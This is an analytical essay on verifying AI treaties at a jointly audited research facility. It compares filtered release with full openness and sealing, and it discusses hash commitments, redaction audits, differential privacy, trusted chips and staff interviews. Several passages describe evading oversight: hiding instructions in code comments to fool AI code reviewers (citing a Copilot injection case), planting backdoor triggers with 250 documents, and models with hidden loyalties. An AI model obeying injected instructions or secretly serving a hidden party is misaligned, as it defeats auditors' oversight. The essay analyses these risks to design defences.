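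This method gives a dishonest author a new place to hide stolen data. Forty random numbers of 256 bits each hold 1,280 bytes, so instead of choosing them at random, the author could use them to encode a short description of a training method. The two governments should therefore generate the numbers jointly, as in Cankaya and colleagues' gateway, and an auditor from each side should recompute every hash before publication.

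The mathematics is ready, since ordinary software routinely uses hash functions, but governments and researchers have less experience using it to enforce agreements. In 2019 Sébastien Philippe, who had worked on the warhead comparisons, and two colleagues proposed that nuclear states commit cryptographically to full declarations of their warheads and reveal those declarations step by step. Scher suggests a signed ledger of AI organisations' code along similar lines. Nobody appears to have tried this approach with redacted safety reports.

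A commitment proves that the text has not changed, but not that the text was true. If the auditors never learned about a monitoring failure, it will be missing from the sealed original too. The commitment is also useless if somebody destroys the full text or the random numbers, so both governments' auditors would need to keep copies inside the site.

### A second reader for the redactions

A second auditor who did not negotiate the redactions could compare the full report with the public version and judge whether each redaction was justified. The auditor would check whether it fits a permitted reason, whether a shorter redaction would have protected the same secret, and whether it makes the public version misleading. The auditor would publish only the totals. For example, reporting that 52 of 60 redactions were justified, five were too long and three had no valid reason would reveal almost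 nothing about the research.

This could start now, because it requires only a competent person with permission to read the report. METR did something similar when it compared the internal and public evidence on Anthropic's monitoring. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that boards, executives and in some cases regulators receive the full audit report when the public gets a redacted one.

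The main weakness is that each new reader might leak. A joint US-Chinese facility could avoid adding readers by having American auditors judge the cuts that China requested and Chinese auditors judge the American ones, since both teams have already read the original. Each team would have good reason to challenge the other side's excuses. But this would not expose cuts that both governments wanted. To catch those, the site would need a reader from neither country, perhaps one who agreed to stay inside until the secrets had lost most of their value.

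### Asking questions of data that nobody reads

Even auditors who must check the research itself may not need to read all of it. In the AI Futures Project's preferred design, a database inside the research datacenter holds the weights, some of the training data and other sensitive material, and no person can view its contents directly. A filtered site could do the same and let auditors query the database through approved programs.

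An auditor might ask whether any training run last month used more than 10²⁷ operations. The auditor writes a short program to answer the question, and specialists from both governments read it. The program runs on a computer with no outside connection and outputs only "yes" or "no". The site logs the program and its answer so that other auditors can check whether the question was proper.

Several answers together can reveal more than any one of them. Twenty yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one number among a million. Someone can also learn about a single record by comparing a total that includes it with one that doesn't. The governments would therefore have to limit the number of questions or make the answers less exact.

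Differential privacy is a standard way of doing the latter. A program adds random noise to each answer, so including or excluding any one record changes the probability of any given answer by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε at 0.1, that factor is about 1.1. But the guarantee weakens with each question. After ten questions the factor could be 2.7, and after 100 it could be about 22,000, which is hardly any protection. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, includes differential privacy among the controls that developers could use to stop evaluators from learning how to rebuild a model.

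The technique is mature for large tables of personal data, and the US Census Bureau used it for the 2020 census. It would protect a customer's conversation in the facility's database better than a training method, because the company may have used the method in every run, and removing one record would not hide it. Query-only access also depends on the operator having put everything into the database, since a program that searches the records of 400 training runs will not find another run that nobody recorded.

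### Letting a program read the code

Many rules are too complicated to check with a simple query, because deciding whether code breaks them takes some judgement. The site could check these with the AI code reviewer that Scher describes, which could also read experiment logs and research documents.

The site would first hash the code so that the operator could not replace it during the review. Several AI models from different developers would then read it and fill in a fixed form stating which rule, if any, the code seems to break. People would look only at the flagged passages. Auditors could secretly plant violations to measure how often the reviewers miss them.

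False alarms waste auditors' time and weaken security, because each one shows them secret code that broke no rules. Suppose staff and AI agents make 50,000 code changes in a month, and ten break the rules. A reviewer that catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others would send auditors about 509 changes, 500 of them legitimate. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent, auditors would read only about five legitimate changes.

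AI code reviewers are already common, but they are used mainly to find bugs and security flaws. A reviewer checking a facility's releases would also face programmers trying to fool it. Hurel and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak private files. A dishonest programmer could similarly hide instructions in a code comment. Using a fixed form for the reviewer's report limits what a deceived reviewer can leak, but doesn't stop it from approving bad code.

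Auditors also have to confirm that the reviewed code is the code that ran. One method is to add up the chips' working time, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls compute accounting. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If auditors can confirm declared jobs totalling 7 million, 200,000 chip-hours remain unexplained. That is too little for a very large training run, but an experiment that runs on eight chips all month uses only 5,760 chip-hours, so more than 30 of them would fit into the gap. Compute accounting can therefore expose a large hidden training run but not the small tests in which researchers develop many new methods.

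### Where the checking programs run

The computer that runs these programs raises the same problem of trust as an instrument for inspecting warheads.

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip that even the computer's owner should be unable to read. The auditors and the operator agree on a program and record its hash. The chip loads the program and the secret data into the protected area, then uses a key stored in the chip to sign a statement containing the hash of the program that ran. Auditors could use such a chip to run a safety test without seeing the model's weights or showing the operator the test questions. If the hash of the weights matched that of the model in public use, the auditors would also know that the operator had not submitted a better-behaved model for the test.

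NVIDIA and Apple already sell chips with features of this kind. But MIRI's *Summary* of ways to verify AI agreements warns that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. Anyone who extracted the secret key could sign false statements. China is also unlikely to trust a protected area designed by an American company. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that researchers have sabotaged chips just by changing the chemical impurities in the silicon, which is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

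Its author would prefer that each government bring its own computer. Both computers would run the same agreed program on the same data in a sealed room, and an answer would leave only after the two outputs had been compared. A false answer would then require sabotaging both machines. For heavy calculations, each side's small trusted computer could pass the work to a fast chip that neither side trusts. The chip would receive the inputs but not the operator's claimed answer, so it could not simply repeat that answer.

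This arrangement is still a working draft. A deliberate fault can leak one bit to the other side, so the governments would have to agree how many faults to tolerate before they investigate. Harack and colleagues think verification inside datacenters could be possible within a few years, given serious effort, special-purpose hardware and a datacenter that both sides have checked.

### What staff can confirm

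People can provide evidence much sooner than technology can. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical (security features in chips, network taps, and sensors that measure things such as power use). The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. Baker and colleagues expect a state to be able to get around the technical layers until substantial further research is done, whereas the other three could give some assurance with little preparation.

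Auditors can interview staff about a specific training run without asking how the training method works. For example, they can ask who approved the run, how long it lasted and whether anyone switched off the monitoring. If auditors choose staff at random and question them separately, a false story is harder to maintain.

The chance that someone reveals a hidden training run depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each person who knows has a 5 per cent chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is 79 per cent when 30 people know (1 − 0.95³⁰), but 14 per cent when only three know. Compartments that protect insights from spies therefore also make it easier to hide a violation from auditors. The calculation assumes that people decide independently, so it overstates the chance of disclosure if they all fear the same employer.

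Auditors could interview staff, as inspectors already have the right to do under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The main weakness of interviews is that people can lie, especially after coaching. Scher suggests that an official from the researcher's own country might oversee an interview to prevent misconduct, but this could also discourage a frightened witness from speaking. Better lie detectors would help, but scientists have not shown that polygraphs screen people reliably.

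Multi-party attestations are even cheaper. Scher would require at least five employees from different divisions to regularly sign statements that no forbidden research is under way or planned. The proposal follows the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, under which the chief executives and finance chiefs of American public companies certify their accounts and risk prison for false statements. A company could start doing this right away. Signing would discourage managers from ignoring forbidden research, but Scher expects attestations to be ineffective against a highly competent adversary. A state that runs a secret project can choose signatories who know nothing about it.

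Scher and Thiergart judge that most of the technical methods they examined need years of development, but that greater physical access can often take their place. A facility that opened soon would therefore have to give auditors access to more of its secrets than one that opened after those methods were ready.

### Grading access

Not every auditor needs the same access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, separate access to the model, information about it, and time to work. They then define three levels:

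- **AL1:** the evaluator can question the model and read its answers, and receives basic information. This might suit a minor update.
- **AL2:** the evaluator can also see some of the model's internal calculations and fine-tune it, and receives substantial information. This might suit a release with a significant jump in ability.
- **AL3:** the evaluator can inspect the whole model and receives comprehensive information. This might suit a model whose release depends on the results.

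More of one resource, such as documents, does not always make up for less of another, such as time. An evaluator with a week cannot make much use of a thousand pages of documents, and even complete documents may not reveal a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour) that somebody has trained into the weights. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week.

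Hurel and colleagues use these levels in a matrix that rates the security risks of each kind of access. A "high" rating means an attack would be significantly harder without that access. The table shows the ratings most relevant to a restricted facility. A dash means the matrix gives no rating.

| What the evaluator can use | Theft of the model | Learning how to rebuild it | Tampering with it | Accidental exposure |
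|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | Medium | Low | – | Low |
| Model internals, read only | High | Medium | – | High |
| Model internals, with power to change them | Medium | – | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | High |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | High |
| The computers that run the model | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |

The power to change a model is the most dangerous kind of access across all the risks in the matrix. An auditor who needs to fine-tune a model to bring out hidden abilities could work on a copy that the site destroys afterwards. Hurel and colleagues also warn about accounts that stay open after an evaluation ends. The site can prevent this by making accounts expire automatically.

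The ratings are rough and come from published research, known incidents and discussions with 39 experts. Google supported the project. The ratings cover private evaluators, not officials of a rival state, who would have more reason to steal and more help doing it. The matrix has no separate row for research code, which such officials would probably most want to see.

Auditors' work could be divided by how much access each task needs. Auditors who check releases need the log and the outgoing reports, but not the models' internals. Those who check redactions need the full reports, but not the code. Only a small group investigating the research itself would need to see flagged code or data, and the governments could give that group the longest postings and the longest waiting period before going home. Giving every auditor the same access as this group would expose far more people to the facility's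 best methods for little extra assurance.

### Objections to relying on auditors

A few dozen auditors could not follow the work of thousands of researchers and perhaps millions of AI agents. The AI Futures Project uses this point to argue for full openness, because a cheat can predict what a small, overworked team will check more easily than what the whole public might look for. Programs can do most of the routine reading and choose samples at random, which makes the checks harder to predict. But judging a safety case takes experts, who are scarce, and neither sampling nor faster software makes up for the shortage.

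Auditors may also grow too close to the people they inspect. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and observe cooling-off periods when they move between auditing and industry. They also want standard terms, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and an "auditor of auditors" that can withdraw accreditation. Their model for this body is the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. These rules would help with private evaluators. In a joint facility, the rivalry between the two teams provides a different safeguard, but it fails when both governments want to hide something.

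An honest auditor can still be deceived. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they justify, and only at the highest of four levels could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible. The best defence for now is to compare sources that the operator would struggle to falsify together, such as power use, chip-hours, network records and separate interviews. A state could rehearse its deception on a secret copy of the monitoring system, but each time it cheated, it would have to get past every check at once.

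The checking tools could themselves be compromised. Using separate machines and several AI reviewers reduces that risk. Keeping committed records also helps, because auditors can search them again years later with new software that a cheat cannot test against today. Hashes will sometimes fail to match by accident, for example when a stray particle changes one bit in a computer's memory, and these mismatches look the same as those caused by sabotage. The agreement will soon collapse if the governments treat every mismatch as cheating, but excusing them all would let a cheat pass off sabotage as error. The governments need to agree beforehand on a series of steps, each requiring more disclosure, that ends with a finding of accident or intent.

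The hardest objection is that outsiders must trust auditors whose evidence they cannot see. Brundage and colleagues reply that other industries already depend on this kind of trust. Investors, for example, rely on financial auditors who read confidential accounts. Publishing everything would also expose legitimate secrets that few readers could interpret anyway. But investors usually find out that an audit was wrong, because the company runs out of money. The public might not discover an error in a secret safety case until the system had done serious harm.

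To give outsiders something to test in the meantime, the facility could publish how many planted violations the auditors caught and hold a yearly lottery to open some of the passages that reviewers had cut three years earlier. If 5 per cent of the cuts had no good reason, opening 60 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of exposing at least one. The commitments would prove that the opened text was the original. Reviewers would know that any cut might later appear in public next to the reason they gave for it. However, a government could still insist on exempting the passages it most wanted to hide.

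## Is filtered release better than full openness or a sealed facility?

If the facility published its research, outsiders would no longer have to trust auditors whose evidence they cannot see, but covert projects could read the research too. A sealed facility would keep most of the research from covert projects, but outsiders would depend almost completely on the auditors. Whether filtered release is a good compromise depends on how much it would keep inside and what a covert project could do with what was released.

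### How much each regime would leak

The AI Futures Project has guessed what share of algorithmic progress would leak under each regime.

| Regime | Share that leaks | Who can criticise a safety case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | About 67% | Anyone | Covert projects can read most new methods at once |
| Filtered transparency | About 47% | People inside, and outsiders as far as the redactions allow | A small group may share a mistake or a bias |
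| Algorithmic security | About 14% | Only people who cannot leave | Nobody outside can oversee the work |

The group calls these estimates very rough, says its members are not security experts, and would welcome forecasts from people who are. The numbers are only the group's judgement, because nobody has measured what share of progress leaks from a comparable site. They also depend heavily on the kind of progress made. Under total transparency, a new architecture would become public but much of the training data would not, which is presumably why the group expects only two thirds to leak. Even a sealed site would send out weights, which reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

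The gap between openness and filtering is 20 percentage points. To see what that could mean, suppose that methods inside the facility improve by a factor g each year and that a covert project obtains a fixed share of each year's improvement. If openness leaks a share d more than filtering, then after t years it has made each hidden chip more productive by an extra factor of

gᵈᵗ

With a 20-point gap, five years of openness give away one extra year of progress (0.20 × 5 = 1). The table shows the extra factor after five years for three possible gaps.

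| Gap between openness and filtering | Methods improve threefold a year (the historical rate) | Methods improve by 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| 20 points (the group's guess) | 3 | 1.2 |
| 40 points | 9 | 1.4 |

The pace of legal research matters more here than the size of the gap. If the two governments held algorithmic progress to 20 per cent a year, a 40-point gap would do less damage than a 20-point gap at the historical rate. The group thinks top-level security for insights is incredibly difficult, so it relies mainly on having fewer new insights to leak. If the slowdown failed, filtering would be much more useful, and sealing the site would reduce the damage further. By the same formula, the 33-point difference between filtering and sealing amounts to a factor of about six over five years at the historical rate, but only about 1.35 at the slower one.

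A single percentage also doesn't distinguish between blocking a leak and delaying it. The covert project falls further behind every year if redaction keeps a fifth of all insights inside for good, but stays one year behind if redaction only delays each insight by a year. The group has asked for forecasts of when insights would leak as well as how many, which would be more useful than a better estimate of the total.

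### The case for publishing nearly everything

The AI Futures Project recommends openness because it fears poor regulation more than covert projects. Under filtering, the people inside would have to find every false assumption in a safety case themselves. Publication would let academics, rival companies and independent critics look for errors too, and would give judges some evidence when a company accused its regulator of bias. Because anyone could buy computing time at the research sites, many more people could also do safety research on the latest models.

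Another argument is that outsiders often cannot say beforehand which facts will matter. A METR staff member, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, recalls having to tie every question for the companies to the risk of misalignment, which ruled out asking them to describe their training in detail. Once the redactions were over and METR could consult more people, those people raised many new considerations. This is one person's account, but it is fairly direct evidence that a wider group of readers notices more.

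Openness should also weaken the incentive to race. A company gains little by inventing a method that its rivals will see at once, particularly if the method makes its models harder to monitor. Under filtering, the company keeps its advantage over rivals, which gives it a reason to play down the method's dangers. Openness might reduce racing less than the group hopes, since companies would still compete for chips, data and customers.

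The group's boldest claim is that total transparency "basically kills" the threat of hidden loyalties, where a model secretly serves its developer or a government, because anyone could trace how a model got its values. But the group's design keeps some datasets in a database that no person can read. Lohn (2026), in testimony to a US commission, mentions studies in which 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model. Someone could hide that many in the unpublished data, and the public would depend on the governments' monitors to find them, much as it would under filtered release. Openness would still expose cruder methods, such as secret instructions or a reward for favouring one party.

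The group admits that openness could discourage some safety research. A company that must publish every result has a reason not to look for bad behaviour in its models, and may prefer "safety theater" that makes it look careful. Under filtering, only auditors and perhaps other companies would see an embarrassing result. The governments could reduce the problem with openness by making certain tests compulsory, but they could not order researchers to pursue a hunch that might embarrass the company.

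Computer security offers some support for openness. Hall, Mundahl and Park note in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* that security experts have resisted for decades the idea that hiding how a system works protects it from attack. That is a good reason to publish how the facility's monitoring works, because a monitor that fails once an attacker understands it was never very strong. It is a much weaker reason to publish training methods, because a covert project can use a published method without attacking the facility.

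### The case for keeping insights inside

Some critics think that spreading insights is the main danger. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, the commenter who wanted security clearances for researchers argued that limits on giant datacenters would not be enough, because if researchers can talk freely, somebody may eventually publish a learning algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The commenter pointed out that most progress so far has come from people giving ideas away, as Google did with the transformer. Another participant replied that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power, so small laboratories are unlikely to make such a discovery.

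Scher would restrict research as well as its publication, because better algorithms and data will gradually undo controls that cover only chips. He guesses informally that making frontier research a crime would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 per cent of the earlier level. So little research would produce few new insights that could leak, but also few of the benefits that the AI Futures Project hopes to get from continued development.

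Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay Situational Awareness argues for something close to a sealed site. It estimates that American companies' secrets could help China as much as having 10 to 100 times more computing power. Aschenbrenner thinks companies could defend these secrets, because perhaps only dozens of people need the full details of any one breakthrough. Trading firms already manage to keep strategies secret that an employee could explain in an hour. He would put researchers in secure government-style rooms, monitor them constantly and greatly reduce their freedom to leave. He accepts that this would slow research, but would rather America work at 90 per cent of its present speed and keep its lead than lose the whole lead to theft.

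But he wants to keep secrets from China, and a joint site would have to admit Chinese auditors. Also, the trading firms protect themselves from competitors, who have far fewer ways to obtain a secret than a state intelligence service does.

A sealed site would also take years to build. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report warning that even the most advanced datacenters under construction were probably vulnerable to espionage and sabotage. The AI Futures Project has long been pessimistic about this, and predicted in its earlier scenario, AI 2027, that spies would obtain highly valuable algorithmic secrets.

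### What an insight is worth without many chips

Much of the disagreement comes down to whether somebody with few chips can discover or use an important insight.

Discovering an algorithmic innovation often takes little computing. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier models they built on. For each one, Barnett added up the computing used in the original paper's experiments and the capacity of the hardware. Scher's figure that eight H100 chips would have been enough for about half of the innovations comes from this work. A cap on total computing at the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would also have allowed about half. The original transformer experiments used eight older chips with less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100.

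The amount of hardware behind innovations that used substantial computing has roughly doubled every year, and if that continues, the typical one will need about 1,000 H100s by 2028. Barnett also counted only published experiments, so the figures omit failed attempts, much of the later work to show that an idea holds up at scale, and the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On the other hand, researchers with few chips would probably use them more carefully than the original teams did.

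This finding weakens the case for secrecy as well as for relying on chip limits. A covert project with a few capable researchers could rediscover many such ideas on a cluster that inspectors would almost certainly miss. Keeping the ideas secret would then delay the project but not stop it from obtaining them.

Getting the full benefit of an insight can take a lot of computing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much extra computing small language models trained with older methods needed to match those trained with newer ones. Most newer methods gave modest gains that did not depend on scale, and together these gains came to less than a factor of ten. The big exception was the transformer, which was about 8 times as efficient as its predecessor at a low level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. The paper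 extrapolated this advantage to about 350 times at 2023 computing budgets, and therefore concluded that large companies had gained far more from better algorithms than small ones.

The two studies are compatible, because a method can take little compute to discover and still help mainly at scale, as the transformer did. But that scale is no longer large. The 2023 budget that Gundlach and colleagues used was 1.3 × 10²² operations, which eight H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed would complete in about 47 days. A small group with a single server could now get nearly all of the advantage that the study attributes to the transformer. A method is out of a small group's reach only if it starts to help at sizes the group still cannot afford. Outsiders don't know how many of today's secret methods are like that.

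Leaks can also vary greatly in value. The same study estimates that the transformer accounts for 72 per cent of the measured efficiency gains on a logarithmic scale. A regime could therefore keep most of its ideas secret and still lose most of the value through one overheard conversation. Conversely, 47 per cent would be a great overestimate in a period when the one important idea stayed inside.

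All these larger multipliers are extrapolations from models with at most 29 million parameters. The study stops at 2023, leaves out reinforcement learning, and describes the existing estimates for better data as highly uncertain. It cites a September 2026 discussion in which Patel and Han argue that progress in pretraining comes mostly from data. If they are right, the 67 per cent estimate for full openness may be too high, because much of the data would stay secret.

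The computing power needed to use a leaked insight gives hardly any protection against a state. AI Futures Project's median estimate for a covert project, discussed in connection with its *Plan A*, was the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, before allowing for the chance of detection. Running at 40 per cent of top speed, that many chips could perform nearly 5 × 10²⁷ operations in three months. By Barnett's figures, training a frontier model in 2025 took about 10²⁶ operations at most. A project of that size could use almost any insight that leaked today, though it would have trouble hiding its electricity use.

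DeepSeek showed publicly what a developer with restricted access to chips can do with good methods. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, while a similar model from Meta took 30.8 million on better chips. The saving is probably smaller than this elevenfold difference suggests, and DeepSeek had money and skilled engineers as well as insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that DeepSeek's cost figure excludes earlier research and experiments, and that analysts put its total hardware spending above $500 million.

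Criminals and other small groups would gain most from methods for improving a finished model, such as fine-tuning or scaffolding (software that helps a model plan and use tools). Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a small team could afford to apply these methods to a free public model. Neither Barnett nor Gundlach and colleagues studied them. Reviewers should therefore be at least as careful with a short note on fine-tuning as with the design of a very large training run.

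### Could research be steered towards large scale?

The AI Futures Project wants to investigate whether governments could encourage algorithms that work well at large scale but not at small scale. Leaks of such algorithms would mostly help the legal sites, where the chips are. There is some reason to think this could happen without much encouragement. Economists often write an AI system's capability as

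C = A × T

where T is the computing used in training and A is the quality of the algorithms. On that model, a better algorithm helps small and large developers in the same proportion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that the results of Gundlach and colleagues contradict this, but suggests that past methods may favour large scale because companies were increasing their computing as they developed them. The plan would keep adding chips to the legal sites, so researchers there would probably go on finding methods that need many chips.

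Barnett expects a shortage of chips to push researchers towards ideas that need less computing, so a covert project with few chips would look for such ideas. Some of the most dangerous insights might therefore come from hidden research, which rules about what leaves a declared site would not affect.

Total transparency would also let a covert project test its ideas at scale. Its agents could pose as ordinary customers and pay for large experiments at the research sites. They would have to disguise the purpose of the experiments because the records would be public, but they would get results that no small hidden cluster could produce. They could not buy this access under filtering.

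Even temporary secrecy can be useful. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), a paper on how developers with less computing power catch up, treats secret methods as slowing this process. In its model, these developers still catch up eventually if the field as a whole keeps sharing some progress. A few years' delay might be enough if the governments used the time to make the technology safe.

### Covert projects against bad decisions

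In the comments on Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the AI Futures Project estimated a chance of about 10 per cent that a covert project would reach AI at the level of top human experts before 2040 without being detected. The estimate assumes the plan's total transparency, so it already allows for leaks. The group also assumes that the covert project would have about a thirtieth of the computing that the leading companies had before the deal. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of the plan, say that about 99 per cent of AI computing is in large datacenters that governments could declare, and that a project running on smuggled chips could not keep pace.

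Suppose that filtering would cut the chance of a successful covert project from 10 per cent to 5, and that such a project would do as much harm as a disastrous decision to approve an unsafe system. Openness would then be the better choice if it made a disastrous approval more than five percentage points less likely. That seems achievable if thousands of outsiders examine the safety cases. But if the chance of a successful covert project were 40 per cent and filtering halved it, openness would have to make a disastrous approval more than 20 percentage points less likely. The group reports that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains very uncertain.

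Filtering might not even halve the risk, because the United States and China, the countries most likely to run a covert project, would already have auditors inside the facility. Publication makes far more difference to other states, rival companies and criminals, but they mostly have fewer chips and so can do less with what they learn. The gap between openness and filtering therefore probably matters less than the group's 20 points suggest. The main exceptions are ways of improving existing models that need little computing power, and countries rich enough to buy or build large datacenters but with no auditors at the site.

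### What companies and governments would accept

Total transparency faces strong political opposition. The AI Futures Project expects leading companies and much of the US executive branch to dislike it, since competitors and rival states could use what they learned. According to Planned Obsolescence, it would force the world's most powerful companies to give up enormously valuable intellectual property, and the United States to give up much of its lead over China. Its writer would prefer full openness but expects more limited outside auditing, which METR is trying to develop.

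AI companies have recently become less open. Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports an average score of 40 out of 100 on an index of how much they disclose, well below the year before. Oza, a reader of the proposal, favours open algorithms with closed weights and expects companies to object, but notes that the computer scientist Boaz Barak has endorsed more transparency.

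Political opposition in Washington would make any sharing difficult. Yusuf Mahmood told a House committee in April 2026 that China's frontier AI was about seven months behind America's, and attributed much of China's success to a state-backed campaign to steal American technology. Members of Congress who believe that would be reluctant to vote to publish the same secrets. They might also reject Chinese auditors, so filtered release would be easier to defend only in comparison with full openness. It would at least let companies keep some methods from each other, and let officials tell voters that they had not given everything away.

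According to Mowshowitz, some critics think China would accept equality with the United States but not a deal that preserved American superiority, while Washington would insist on staying ahead. Openness would help meet China's demand but make the deal harder for Washington to accept. Mowshowitz replies that agreements often look impossible until circumstances change, as lockdowns and huge cash payments did before the COVID-19 pandemic.

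*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, welcomes public knowledge of how companies train AI but objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes once everybody can see the research. In the plan's scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on a model that keeps learning while people use it. American regulators want a ban, Chinese regulators do not, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until China gives way. The critic doubts that either country would agree to this. One of the scenario's authors replied that even this arrangement would improve on the present, and invited better ideas. Filtered release also lacks a procedure for settling disputes, and it would add disputes over redactions for the governments to settle.

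The critic also fears for users' privacy. The plan would let only about one in a million of the chips that serve users run with guaranteed deletion of conversations, and the governments could monitor the rest. The author replied that the plan would still work if a much larger share of chips ran this way. Hiding more of the research, as filtered transparency would, would not protect users' privacy, because it would use the same kind of inference datacenters.

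The AI Futures Project itself asks whether some variant of its plan would be much easier to achieve politically while keeping many of the benefits, and gives filtered transparency as an example. Starting with filtering would also leave more choices open, because governments can publish a secret method later but cannot take back a published one. They could release safety cases and monitoring methods early, and hold back training methods until the slowdown had proved effective. But officials and companies might get used to the secrecy and keep finding reasons to extend it, so the original treaty would need to set dates for wider publication.
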